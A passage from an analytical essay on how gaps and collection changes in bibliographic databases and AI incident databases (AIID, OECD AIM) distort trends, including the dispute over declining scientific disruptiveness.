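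For recent papers in leading journals, the differences are much smaller. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (Lovakov and Sterligov, 2026) covers 200 institutions from 2020 to 2025. To isolate the effect of affiliations, it uses only journals for which both databases had nearly the same number of papers. The institutions had 6.8% fewer papers in OpenAlex than in Scopus. The gap grew from 4.9% for 2020 to 8.2% for 2024, then shrank to 6.6% for 2025. If output had been constant in Scopus from 2020 to 2024, it would have fallen by about 3.5% in OpenAlex, which is unlikely to mislead anyone. The order of the institutions by size was almost the same in both databases.

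The shortfall was much larger than average in some fields, journals and institutions. It was 36.3% in haematology but almost zero in chemistry. Thirty of the 630 journals accounted for 61% of the missing credits. Many of the worst journals were in particle physics and astronomy, where a paper can have authors from dozens of institutions. One Max Planck institute had 159 papers in Scopus and none in OpenAlex.

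The two 2026 studies disagree about why affiliations go missing. Ding thinks that OpenAlex mainly fails to match the text of an address to an institution in its register, because 89% of the institutions there have a country. But that figure doesn't show that OpenAlex had the address text to match. Lovakov and Sterligov compared 4,645 credits that appeared only in Scopus, and found just two cases where OpenAlex had the institution's name in the text but didn't assign it. Far more often, the text was missing for the relevant author or for all authors. Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck did find matching failures in a hand-checked sample of 30 African papers. All 30 had complete address text, but six lacked at least one institution. Both faults occur, and the evidence from leading journals suggests that missing text is the bigger one there.

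### Why some papers have fuller records

The largest gaps begin with the choice of journals. Web of Science applies 28 criteria when selecting them (Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado, 2026, *The 'Big Three' of Scientific Information*). Scopus receives about 3,500 applications a year. Of these, 34% meet its minimum standards and about half of those are accepted, or roughly one in six overall. Scopus requires abstracts in English and references in the Roman alphabet, which favours some countries whatever the quality of their research. English accounts for 96% of recent journal publications in Web of Science, 91% in Scopus and 78% in OpenAlex.

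The review also cites a survey of more than 25,000 journals that use Open Journal Systems, a free publishing program. About 80% of these journals are in the Global South. Web of Science covers 1.2% of them, Scopus 5.7% and OpenAlex 63.8%.

Once a journal is in OpenAlex, the contents of its records depend heavily on what its publisher deposits with Crossref, which doesn't clean or complete the deposits. *Crowdsourcing open citations with CROCI* (2019) reports that many publishers deposited no reference lists in early 2019. The American Chemical Society had supplied them for 32% of its publications and the University of Chicago Press for 9%, and both kept the lists closed to the public. Borrego and Urbano report that Elsevier, Taylor & Francis, the engineering society IEEE and the American Chemical Society deposited no abstracts in 2023 or 2024.

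A publisher can supply one metadata field and withhold another. The American Chemical Society withheld its abstracts, yet the German institutions had almost the same number of papers from its journals in OpenAlex as in Scopus. Researchers therefore can't rate the completeness of a publisher or database with a single score.

Language adds to the problem. *Beyond openness* (2025) found references for only 7% of about 1.5 million Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex. But for papers from 2015 to 2022 that are also in Web of Science and Scopus, OpenAlex links roughly 35 references per paper to indexed works, against 33 for the other two. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) found that these shared papers make up 74.3% of Web of Science's records for the period but only 21.8% of OpenAlex's. A test limited to shared papers will tend to make OpenAlex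 look more complete than it is, because it leaves out most of the records with gaps.

### Papers that arrive late

Databases undercount recent publications because papers take time to be indexed. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, warns that indexing can take months, so data downloaded early in the year may miss papers from the end of the previous year. If every paper took three months to index and publication were steady, a count made on 1 January would miss a quarter of the previous year's papers. Elsevier gives an average of two to three weeks for Scopus, and with that delay the count would miss only 4% to 6%.

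Databases also add old material, so the count for a year long past can still rise. Scopus added nearly 1,200 journals in 2021, and databases often index the back issues of journals they add. Differences in how databases date papers cause a smaller shift. OpenAlex tends to use the date a paper first appeared online, and Web of Science the date of the journal issue. In one comparison that Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado cite, the two databases listed different years for 8.1% of the papers.

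Late entry of affiliations might explain part of the recent deterioration in OpenAlex, such as the rise in the share of works without a country between 2022 and 2023. To check this, an analyst would have to save a copy of the data, wait a year and count the same publication years again. If the 2023 share had dropped towards the 2022 share, the affiliations had been entered late.

### Growth of science or growth of coverage

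A database can grow because scientists publish more or because it covers more of what they publish. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado counted the articles, reviews and letters that Web of Science, Scopus and OpenAlex hold for each year from 2015 to 2024. The annual number rose by 60% in Web of Science (from 1.86 to 2.97 million), 57% in Scopus (from 2.16 to 3.39 million) and 8% in OpenAlex (from 5.35 to 5.78 million).

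These series can't all be measuring the growth of science. If OpenAlex's share of the world's papers stayed the same, science grew by 8% and Web of Science's share rose by nearly half. If Web of Science's share stayed the same, science grew by 60% and OpenAlex's share fell by about a third. Both shares may have changed, because Web of Science has added an index, now with 9,504 titles, for journals that don't yet meet the standards of its main indexes, and OpenAlex lost a major source when Microsoft's catalogue closed.

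The count moved in opposite directions in Web of Science and OpenAlex in both 2022 and 2023. For 2022, it rose by 3.5% in Web of Science and fell by 8.3% in OpenAlex, and for 2023, it fell by 3.1% in Web of Science and rose by 3.9% in OpenAlex. Web of Science removed more than 50 journals in 2023, which may have contributed to the fall in its count.

A fairer measure starts with a fixed list of journals that the database covered fully in both years. Growth within that list is real for those journals. The rest comes from journals added to the database, and their founding dates help separate new science in newly founded journals from wider coverage of older ones. For example, a journal founded in 1985 but added in 2020 mostly adds coverage. The fixed list is biased too, because it leaves out new journals, which may account for much of the real growth.

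Changes in classification can also create false growth. In 2022 the CABI Compendium, a reference work on pests and diseases, apparently changed how it labelled its entries, and Dimensions, another bibliographic database, counted nearly 80,000 of them as journal articles. The Scholarly Kitchen points out that this made CABI look like the world's ninth-largest journal publisher for 2022, and that it dropped off the list of largest publishers in 2023.

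### What can be repaired

Many of these errors are easy to avoid once known. The simplest way to avoid the 1991 jump is to search only titles, because nearly every record has one, both before and after the break. This search finds fewer papers but misses them at a steadier rate, which matters more for measuring a trend. The trend would still be wrong if authors changed how often they put "artificial intelligence" in their titles. The false jump of 1998 can be avoided by searching Web of Science's separate country field, which it filled in for American papers from the names of the states.

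Where no better field exists, researchers can look for addresses in the papers themselves. In the 2018 sample, 71 of 176 papers without an address in the database had some address information, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 48% for the true share. As a rough estimate, then, between 5,300 and 7,600 of the 15,959 such articles and reviews from 2015 have records that could be repaired. This assumes that the 144 papers whose text the researchers couldn't obtain were similar to the ones they read, which is doubtful if obscure journals are both harder to obtain and more likely to omit addresses.

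Filling in missing metadata by reading papers is slow, and software does not yet recover all of it. OpenAlex extracts metadata from the PDFs of open-access papers, yet Lovakov and Sterligov found that it credited German institutions with 8.1% fewer papers than Scopus in open-access journals, compared with 6.8% fewer overall. France's research ministry has built a tool, *Works-magnet*, that librarians and research managers use to check and correct French records. Since 2026, paying members of OpenAlex have also been able to attach papers to their own institutions. Both schemes could create new differences over time, because the institutions that take part will seem to become more productive than those that don't.

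Publishers could fix the records at the source, but according to The Scholarly Kitchen, they have little incentive to, because corrections take staff time and often incur fees for resupplying the data.

All these repairs start from an existing record. Finding a paper that has no record requires a second list to compare against. For African research, Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck used African Journals Online, a platform that hosts more than 700 journals from the continent. OpenAlex had 98% of the platform's publications that they could look up by DOI. But 54% of the platform's publications had no DOI, so they could not check whether OpenAlex had those, and journals that can't afford DOIs are probably among the most likely to be missing.

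## Missing references and the reported decline of disruptive science

Gaps in reference lists may have produced one of the best-known findings about modern science. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive", meaning less likely to displace the earlier work they drew on. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) says the study found that average disruptiveness had dropped by around 90%, to almost zero. More than 300 news outlets covered the study, and a recent Trump administration policy paper on research funding cites it. The team attributed the decline partly to researchers relying on "a narrower set of existing knowledge", as quoted in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), a critique of the patent results.

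Vincent Holst and his colleagues think most of the reported decline in disruptive science came from older database records with no references. If so, most of the apparent slowdown was a result of the databases becoming more complete.

### How the index works

Park's team used the CD index (for "consolidation-disruption"). To score a paper, they looked at what other researchers published in the next five years and counted three groups:

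- F, the later papers that cite the scored paper but none of its references
- B, those that cite both the scored paper and at least one of its references
- R, those that cite at least one of its references but not the scored paper

The score is

CD₅ = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

and runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later authors cite the paper without going back to the work behind it.

Suppose a 1980 paper on soil bacteria cites two older studies. Over the next five years, six papers cite it but neither older study, two cite it together with one of the older studies, and twelve cite only the older studies. Its disruption score is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 12) = 0.2.

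Suppose the database has the 1980 paper but not its reference list. The paper is then not linked to the older studies, so the two papers in B move to F and the twelve in R drop out of the calculation. The score becomes (8 − 0) / 8 = 1, the maximum, although the later papers' citations have not changed. Any paper without recorded references scores 1 if at least one later paper cites it within five years. If none does, the formula gives 0/0 and the paper has no score.

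These records can create a trend in the yearly average. If a fraction p of scored papers have no recorded references and the others average m, the overall average is p + (1 − p)m. With m fixed at 0.03, a fall in p from 40% to 10% would lower the overall average by about 70%, from 0.42 to 0.13. As in the earlier example of two types of harm, the overall figure changes because the proportions of the two groups change.

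### The case that the decline came from the data

The 2023 paper's chart of the score distribution showed no cluster at 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced this to a bug in the plotting software, which silently dropped the largest values. The underlying data contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents that scored exactly 1. In their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) accept that the chart was wrong but point out that their calculations included these records. The critics object that the calculations should have excluded them.

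Papers scoring 1 made up only 4.3% of the papers in the main dataset, which came from Web of Science, but they had a large effect on the average because it was so low. Park and colleagues put the average paper's score at 0.040. The papers scoring 1 would alone contribute 0.043, so if that average covers the same papers, the rest averaged slightly below zero. For patents, the average was 0.123 and those scoring 1 contributed 0.049, so the other patents contributed more to their average than the other papers did to theirs. This is consistent with the critics' finding that removing every record scoring 1 almost eliminated the decline for papers and substantially reduced it for patents.

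Because the public version of the Web of Science data didn't show which papers lacked references, Holst and colleagues used SciSciNet, a free dataset in which they could score the disruptiveness of 39.9 million papers. About 8.9 million of them, or 22%, scored 1, and 97% of those had no recorded references. The share of such records fell between 1944 and 2011, along a curve that closely resembled the reported decline in disruptiveness. Removing papers that scored 1 had much the same effect in several other collections, including PubMed and the archive of the American Physical Society.

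The team drew 100 papers and 100 patents at random from the records that had no references and scored 1, then checked the original documents for references. They found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did cite earlier work. Given the sample size, the true figure for such papers in SciSciNet is probably between 86% and 97%.

They also added a yes-or-no variable for "no recorded references" to the statistical model from the 2023 study, which raised the share of variation in papers' scores that the model explained from 15% to 95%. In SciSciNet, then, the index measures little besides whether a record has a reference list.

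The same table shows how much of the trend was left:

| Estimated fall in the CD index | Original model | With the no-reference variable |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in SciSciNet, 1944–2011 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Patents, 1980–2010 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Holst and colleagues describe the decline for papers as "negated", which is too strong because a quarter of it remained. More than two-fifths of the decline for patents also remained.

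### The reply from Park's team

Park and colleagues argue that the remaining decline is large. They ran the critics' model on their own Web of Science data and found that papers' scores still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. Patents' scores fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010. They compare these declines with the gap between the average Nobel-winning paper and the average paper, which is only about 0.09. They also removed every paper without references from SciSciNet and ranked the rest by disruptiveness. The average rank fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, slightly more than the 13.6-point rise in the proportion of women on research teams, measured the same way.

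The team also faults the critics for judging the trend by eye when their own table showed it to be statistically significant. But with tens of millions of papers, almost any difference is significant, so its size matters more. Ranks can make a small difference in score look large, because most papers score close to zero. By the team's figures, adding 0.082 to a middling paper's score would lift it to the 93rd percentile. The reply makes a good case that some decline remains, but it doesn't establish how much of the 90% fall that is.

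Their other main argument is that SciSciNet contains many records that are not research. They matched 81% of its records to Dimensions, a database with more detailed document types, and found that a fifth of the matched records were not research. The critics' sample included at least 2.8 million editorials, letters, obituaries, corrections and similar items, 1.5 million books and conference proceedings, and 254,000 reviews of products or artworks. It also included 456 *For Dummies* guides and 24 picture books about Curious George, which are too few to affect an average over 39.9 million papers.

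This non-research content shrank from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010. Park and colleagues say that shift is large enough to produce the whole decline in records without references. A record with no references is correct for an editorial that cites nothing, so on their account the decline could have happened without any improvement in the metadata.

That is hard to reconcile with the original documents. If most records without references were for documents that cite nothing, a random sample of 100 of these records should have included many more than seven such documents. Both sides could still be partly right, because letters and scholarly books often cite earlier work, and a database can lose their references too.

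The document-type argument also doesn't explain the Web of Science result. The 2023 study had already restricted that dataset to research articles, yet its trend almost disappeared too when the critics removed the papers that scored 1. Missing reference lists may have become rarer there too, or fewer authors may have written articles with no references. Highly disruptive papers may also really have become less common, in which case removing all the top scorers removed part of the trend the study was trying to measure.

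Park and colleagues defend on principle their choice to keep papers without references. Their examples include the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement, Dennis Gabor's invention of holography, and several founding patents in biotechnology. A 1985 paper on the geometry of cutting paper stated that "no references on this topic seem to exist". These examples are good reasons not to treat every empty reference list as a mistake, but weaker reasons to trust the disruption score, because a forgotten note that one person cited gets the same score of 1 as Einstein's paper.

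### Are the same references missing from Web of Science?

The critics checked a hundred papers from SciSciNet, but Park and colleagues had reported the decline using Web of Science data. Park and colleagues found 48 of the hundred papers in Web of Science, which had references for 45 of them. Their study had excluded the other three, two because they were not in English and one because it was not a research article. When they compared the two databases more broadly, references were missing from SciSciNet alone in 19.1% of cases and from Web of Science alone in 1.2%.

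The 93% error rate therefore may not hold for Web of Science. But 1.2% isn't negligible when only 4.3% of the papers scored 1, and the comparison can't reveal references that both databases lack. A better check would be to sample, from each decade, a hundred papers that scored 1 in the Web of Science data and look at the originals. That would give the error rate for each decade to within about ten percentage points. Multiplying each decade's rate by that decade's share of papers that scored 1 would show how much of the trend came from errors.

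Removing records with no references leaves in those with incomplete reference lists, which can also inflate the score. If the database had kept one of the soil paper's two references, some papers in B would probably have moved to F and some in R would have dropped out of the count, so the score would still have been too high. If older records have more of these incomplete lists, some of the remaining decline would be false too.

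Both teams also used randomised citation networks, in which a computer shuffles who cites whom but keeps each paper's year, number of references and number of citations. Holst and colleagues found that the average score fell in the shuffled networks almost exactly as it did in the real one. They took this as proof that records without references drive the decline, since shuffling leaves those records unchanged. Park and colleagues object, apparently correctly, that shuffling also preserves other features of the network, including, in effect, the size of R, so the result can't single out one cause.

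Their own version of the test leaves R out of the formula. Scores then decline in the real network and stay flat in the shuffled ones. But without R, nearly every paper in the shuffled networks scores about 1, whether or not it has references, so a change in the number of empty reference lists could hardly have affected the trend there. Neither form of the test therefore settles whether missing references explain the reported decline.

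### Where the dispute stands in 2026

*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026, almost three years after the critics submitted theirs. By then, the critique's title said only that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. The critics' university, VUB, still maintains that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected, though Vincent Ginis, who led the research, adds that this doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, maintains that a large decline remains.

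They also disagree about whether the critics have tested the right data. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that Holst's team says it reconstructed the Web of Science analysis, while Funk says the team did so improperly. Outsiders can't easily check, because the licence prevented Park's team from sharing the full data. Curry and Waltman decline to take sides but blame the reliance on closed data for much of the confusion. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not yet fully resolved but that there were signs of a possible compromise.

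Park's team can point to the 105 studies in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory they compiled with two colleagues. One of these studies examined 463,000 physics papers and found a decline from about the 1960s. Many of the studies use the same few databases and would share their gaps, so they do not amount to 105 independent confirmations. The more persuasive studies that Park and colleagues cite include an analysis of 114 million papers that allowed for records without references and still found a decline, and others that used the text of documents or the fortunes of companies instead of citations.

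Even a real decline in the index need not mean that science is becoming less original. The Economist describes work by Alexander Petersen and colleagues on "citation inflation", which tends to lower scores because there is more to cite as researchers publish more. If twice as many later papers cited the soil paper's two references but not the soil paper itself, R would rise from 12 to 24 and the score would drop from 0.2 to 0.125, with no missing data. Petersen's team found that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015.

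Fang and Evans think the index mixes different kinds of contribution. About 74% of the citations it treats as disruptive are to papers that others cite in isolation, often as a ready-made tool or result rather than because the paper overturned anything. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the measure altogether. They were responding to a *Science* paper that used the index to link a decline in disruption to the absence of mandatory retirement for older academics.

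The evidence so far suggests that records without references produced most of the measured decline in SciSciNet, and that most of those references were missing by mistake. A smaller decline remains in both databases. The share of the original Web of Science trend that came from errors is still unknown.

### Four tests for a trend that may come from gaps

The two teams' methods would work for other databases too, but they need different materials and fail in different ways.

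| Test | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the suspect records | The database alone | Discards genuine cases and keeps partly filled records |
| Hold document type fixed | Reliable type labels | Misses errors that vary within a type |
| Try another database | A second database and a way to match records | Both may have the same gaps, or the second may have more |
| Inspect the originals | The documents themselves | Slow, so samples are small |

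Excluding records with empty reference fields is the easiest test and a sensible first step. If the trend barely changes, the empty fields are unlikely to be its main cause. If it disappears, the analyst still has to check a sample of the original papers to find out whether the database lost their reference lists or the papers never had any. The sample should be large enough to estimate an error rate for each period, because a single rate for all years can't show whether errors became more or less common.

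Likewise, when an AI incident record names no developer, only the original news stories can show whether the database's editors left the name out or the reporters never gave it.

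## How AI incidents enter a database, and how that has changed

AIID relies on people to send in news stories they have read, while AIM relies on software that sorts a daily stream of articles. If either method changes, that database's counts for two years may differ partly because it collected the incidents differently.

### From a news story to an AIID incident

The first entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) came from Google searches. According to the database's own history, its compilers searched for keywords taken from links they already had and read whatever looked relevant in the first three pages of results. An incident that appeared only on later pages therefore had little chance of getting in. The compilers also left out stories that were hypothetical or academic, or that described no real harm.

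Contributors now fill in a web form with the article's URL, author, dates and full text. Most submit stories they happen to come across, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Some look for stories with keyword alerts and searches, and use language models or Google Translate for articles in other languages.

Besides the tests for harm and AI involvement, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check that each submission describes a specific event and includes adequate evidence. If a submission passes, the editor searches for an existing record of the event and, if there is one, adds the report to it.

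Editors face a harder decision when the same system causes the same kind of harm again. They can file the new event as a "variant" of the known incident if the system, causes and harm are all much the same, or give it its own incident number if combining them would hide something important, such as a different place or official response. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that even a rare chatbot error can affect thousands of people when millions use the product, so nobody could list every case.

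One incident number can therefore stand for one victim or for thousands. In one incident that Atherton listed in August 2026, scammers defrauded a mother in the San Francisco Bay Area with a clone of her daughter's voice. In another, Discord's moderation software reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud, is also a single incident. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, but editors date a continuing episode by its first documented harm, so it adds to only one year's count however long it lasts.

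Under the October 2026 version of the editors' guide, editors may record a coordinated campaign as an incident and also record any part of it that has, for instance, its own victim, date or consequences. They should not create an entry for every post or image. The guide lists this rule among the points that are "new or clarified", so editors may already have been following it. If they now split campaigns more often, the database will show more incidents involving influence operations even if the number of operations hasn't changed.

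Editors mark disputed facts with "reportedly" or "allegedly" and name the source of a contested claim that a video is fake. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the record, which can lower the count for a past year.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) describes its criteria as "adaptive" and its set of rules as growing. Its treatment of harms that show up only in statistics appears to have changed. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AIID includes such harms to society, and gave the example of an incident in which YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. Under the 2026 guide, editors should treat a statistical pattern without identifiable events as an issue rather than an incident. A similar finding about YouTube might not count as an incident today, although the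 guide allows exceptions.

Changes to the tags can also affect totals. Editors merge duplicate names for the same company and replace "unknown" with a more informative label, such as "scammers", where the evidence supports one. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that these edits can change a company's total without any new incident.

### How few people send incidents in

AIID had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of these, 123 named contributors sent 4,932 (84%), and an unknown number of anonymous people sent the other 934. The named contributors averaged 40 submissions each, but few were near that average. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents and found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The most prolific were current or former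 editors of the database.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that seven submitters accounted for just over 70% of the 657 incidents in AIID as of May 2024.

| Submitter | Incidents | Share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Atherton | 149 | 23% |
| Anonymous | 96 | 15% |
| Khoa Lam | 93 | 14% |
| Ingrid Dickinson | 49 | 7% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 29 | 4% |
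| AIAAIC | 25 | 4% |
| Kate Perkins | 21 | 3% |

Five of these seven submitters are named people, who together submitted 52% of the incidents. The other two are "Anonymous", which covers everyone who gave no name, and AIAAIC, the rival catalogue. If Atherton had stopped submitting and nobody had picked up the same stories, AIID would have had nearly a quarter fewer incidents, with no change in the amount of harm.

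The number of named contributors has grown much more slowly than the database. Paeth and colleagues thanked 96 named submitters in 2024, when AIID held just over 750 incidents. By spring 2026, the number of named contributors had risen 28% to 123, while the number of incidents had nearly doubled to 1,460. The regular contributors were probably doing more, although anonymous submissions may explain some of the growth.

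Because so few people are involved, their interests can affect the data. Richards and colleagues counted seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They suspect that this focus partly reflects sampling bias, because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. They also decided not to measure public interest by the number of articles attached to an incident, which ranges from 1 to 58. One prolific submitter had told them about stopping the search for more articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

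### The 2022 dip and the Balkan searches

The earliest recorded disruption to AIID's intake was in 2022, and it is also the most poorly documented. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) observed in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* that AIID took in fewer reports that year, which they attributed to a limitation in data collection and not to a real decline in incidents. They were business students writing on AIID's own blog, and they gave no figures and did not explain what the limitation was.

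If they are right, the dip matters because 2022 is a common starting year for trends. Booth's figure of 50% annual growth from 2022 to 2024 means the count multiplied by 2.25 in two years. Suppose collection problems had cut the 2022 count by a fifth and the gap remained when Booth looked. With steady collection, the count would have multiplied by only 1.8, or about 34% a year. Editors often add old incidents, so they may have filled the gap before Booth looked.

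The changes in 2026 are much clearer. In a roundup published that May, Atherton described running "concentrated searches" of news and fact-checking sites in Southeastern Europe for incidents that AIID had missed. Between February and April, AIID added 109 incidents, and the largest group was 22 scams using synthetic media. Nine of those scams came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and eight of the nine promoted medical products, typically with fake endorsements from local doctors or celebrities. At least seven dated from 2023 or 2024, so a search in 2026 raised the counts for those years.

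Without those nine, there would have been 13 scams, fewer than the 16 incidents of political misinformation, though at least one of the 16 also came from Bulgaria. The ranking of harms in that batch therefore depended partly on which countries' news an editor chose to search.

Over the next three months, the same thing happened on a larger scale with Kosovo. Reports of manipulated media around its election prompted Atherton to look closely at the local press and then work backwards through it, collecting incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, yet it accounts for at least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, including 14 of the batch's 25 political incidents. Without those 14, politics would have ranked joint sixth among the ten groups instead of second.

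Atherton warned in August that such concentrations "should not be interpreted as measures of how frequently harms occurred". The warning also applied to that batch's clusters of autonomous-vehicle incidents and older chatbot harms, since all of these concentrations partly reflect what editors had been researching.

The searches made AIID more complete, much as Scopus becomes more complete when it indexes the back issues of a newly added journal. Readers could mistake the added incidents for a surge in new harm in the Balkans. If the editors later turn to another region and nobody keeps reading Kosovo's newspapers, incidents there will appear to have declined even if they haven't.

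An analyst could reduce both errors by counting only incidents reported by outlets that AIID has drawn on every year, the equivalent of a fixed list of journals. This would probably include *The Guardian*, the largest single source in Agarwal and Nene's data with 143 reports, and exclude most Kosovan outlets. But it would not correct for changes in how thoroughly contributors read *The Guardian*.

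### Money and editors' time

The searches took time, and AIID has little to spare. Atherton and McGregor list editor capacity among the limits on coverage, along with language, press freedom and access to legal records. McGregor (2026) wrote in *Funding the AIID* that the project had always run on a tight budget and now faced rising costs. In November 2025, visitors downloaded as much data as nearly 80,000 copies of the complete database, and the hosting bill jumped in December.

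McGregor was looking for sponsors, mainly among companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services, to help pay for hosting and for adding and labelling incidents. McGregor did not claim that a shortage of funds had kept any particular incident out, and AIID has added incidents faster since then. Still, when a few people submit most of the incidents, one more paid editor could noticeably raise the number recorded.

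Sponsorship could also affect which incidents enter the database. In an appeal for sponsors, McGregor offered them "direct input into the development of the database", and if they asked for better coverage of their own industries, the mix of incidents could shift. McGregor also mentioned automated pipelines and separate databases for particular types of incident as possible projects, and either could change the collection process far more than a regional search did.

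### From a news article to an AIM entry

AIM's news supplier, Event Registry, tags each group of related articles with concepts, according to the OECD. AIM retrieves the groups with AI-related tags, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". At this step, AIM could miss the story of the nurse who lost her housing benefit if the reporter wrote only about a "computer score", and no later step could recover it.

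A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each group of articles and discards the groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then do the same for the full text of each article, and the entry takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the entry is labelled a hazard, even if the summary looked like an incident. A third model, o3-mini, compares the new entry with the ten existing entries that have the most similar summaries to determine whether it belongs with any of them.

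About 1,000 groups go through this process every day. The OECD says in one place that this produces around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that the average is 30. AIM's total grew by about 5,000 between spring and early December 2026, or roughly 25 a day, although some of the growth may have come from work on older records.

By any of these figures, the software rejects the great majority of what it reads, so a small error rate can have a large effect. If it wrongly accepted 1% of the irrelevant groups, it would add about ten false entries a day. A new model that halved this rate would add about five fewer false entries a day, which would look like a fall in incidents on a chart.

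In November 2024, the OECD switched AIM's classifier for incidents and hazards from traditional machine learning to language models and began re-annotating older records with the new method. Its methodology includes no estimate of how the switch affected the counts. Until the re-annotation is finished, a chart that spans November 2024 may partly compare two classifiers, much as a chart of AI papers that spans 1991 compares searches with and without abstracts.

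Re-annotating the old records may not remove the break entirely. If the OECD re-examines only the stories the old system accepted, it can remove false alarms but can't recover incidents the old system rejected. The database would then show too few incidents for the years before the switch. Re-examining the full archive of AI news would avoid this problem.

The news supply may also have changed, but the evidence is weak. In its launch announcement, the OECD cited 150,000 news sources and more than a million articles a day. According to the current methodology, Event Registry processes just over 150,000 articles a day. Taken literally, these figures imply a severe cut, but 150,000 appears in both descriptions, so somebody may have confused sources with articles.

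The OECD is developing a form for public submissions and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These sources should include incidents that the news missed, so the count will probably rise once they are added.

### One event, several entries

AIM misses many harms and counts some others more than once. The software adds articles to an entry for four days after the event first appears. The OECD acknowledges that articles published later are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

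Suppose a teenager dies by suicide in March after long conversations with a chatbot. Newspapers report the death, and AIM creates an entry. The parents sue in August, a judge lets the case proceed in November, and the company settles the following February. Each time, the software should match the new report to the March entry and merge them, but a summary of a settlement may not look much like a summary of a death. AIM could end up with four entries, three in one year and one in the next. AIID's editors would attach all four stories to a single incident.

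A composite story, which covers several cases or a general problem, causes a different kind of error. Paeth and colleagues note that journalists often merge incidents into a larger narrative and leave out the details needed to separate them. AIM may list such an article as a new incident even if all the cases in it are old. It may also count an article that reveals fifty new cases as a single incident.

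AIID has composite entries too. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm were covered by AIID's twelve matches for chatbots and self-harm in 2025. The estimate was between 10,014 and 110,025, and nearly all of these instances came from two composite entries. One of the two was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

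Overcounting in AIM can also change quickly. In the same researchers' AIM results for chatbots and self-harm, the number of entries per distinct case rose from 8 in 2024 to about 26 in 2025. The sample is tiny. Other subjects may also have far fewer repeats, because chatbot suicides have attracted unusually many lawsuits and commentaries.

Overcounting some harms does not make up for missing others, even when the total is correct. If 1,000 harms occurred and AIM found 5% of them but created 20 entries for each, it would show 1,000 entries while missing 950 harms. If newspapers then published fewer follow-up stories and the average fell to 10 entries per harm, the count would halve even though AIM had found just as many harms.

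Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many harms go unrecorded that a database with some duplicates still gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. They are probably right about totals, but their argument doesn't help with measuring trends.

### What the news selects for

Even a perfect classifier could find only harms that reporters had written about. Richards and colleagues conclude that AIID does not straightforwardly represent the incidents that happen. They say this problem is common in incident reporting, where the data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than what happened.

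They argue that journalists prefer to cover surprising or controversial incidents, which leaves out many harms that are slow, private or not yet well understood. Only a very small fraction of the incidents that make the news reach AIID, and almost all of those come from English-language media.

What journalists consider newsworthy also changes over time. The first robotaxi crash in a city will probably make headlines, but the fiftieth may not, even if it is just as serious. Chen and colleagues found that robots featured prominently in AIID's reports from 2015 to 2018 and much less afterwards, which they took as a sign that journalists had shifted their focus. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, reports about language models and deepfakes surged.

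Their data can't show how much of this came from changes in journalism. Robots may have injured fewer people after 2018, and ChatGPT certainly made possible new kinds of harm that nobody could have reported before it existed. But a rise or fall in stories about one technology is poor evidence of how often it causes harm, unless press interest in that technology stayed about the same.

Comparisons between years would be safer if the databases collected news the same way every year. Mengesha and colleagues rely on biases being stable, "assuming a fixed measurement protocol", but neither AIID nor AIM has had one. The OECD replaced AIM's classifier in November 2024, and in 2026 AIID's lead editor deliberately searched for incidents in countries that the database had largely missed. The evidence for a collection problem in 2022 is weaker, and nobody seems to have measured how much any of these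 changes raised or lowered the counts.

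## Late and incomplete records in AI incident databases

The editors' work affects how many incidents reach AIID late, which readers can measure. Every three months, Atherton publishes a list of the new identifiers with the date of each event. The table below groups the 257 incidents on two of these lists by the year of the event. AIID added these incidents between February and July 2026.

| Year of event | Added February–April 2026 | Added May–July 2026 |
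|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 2 |
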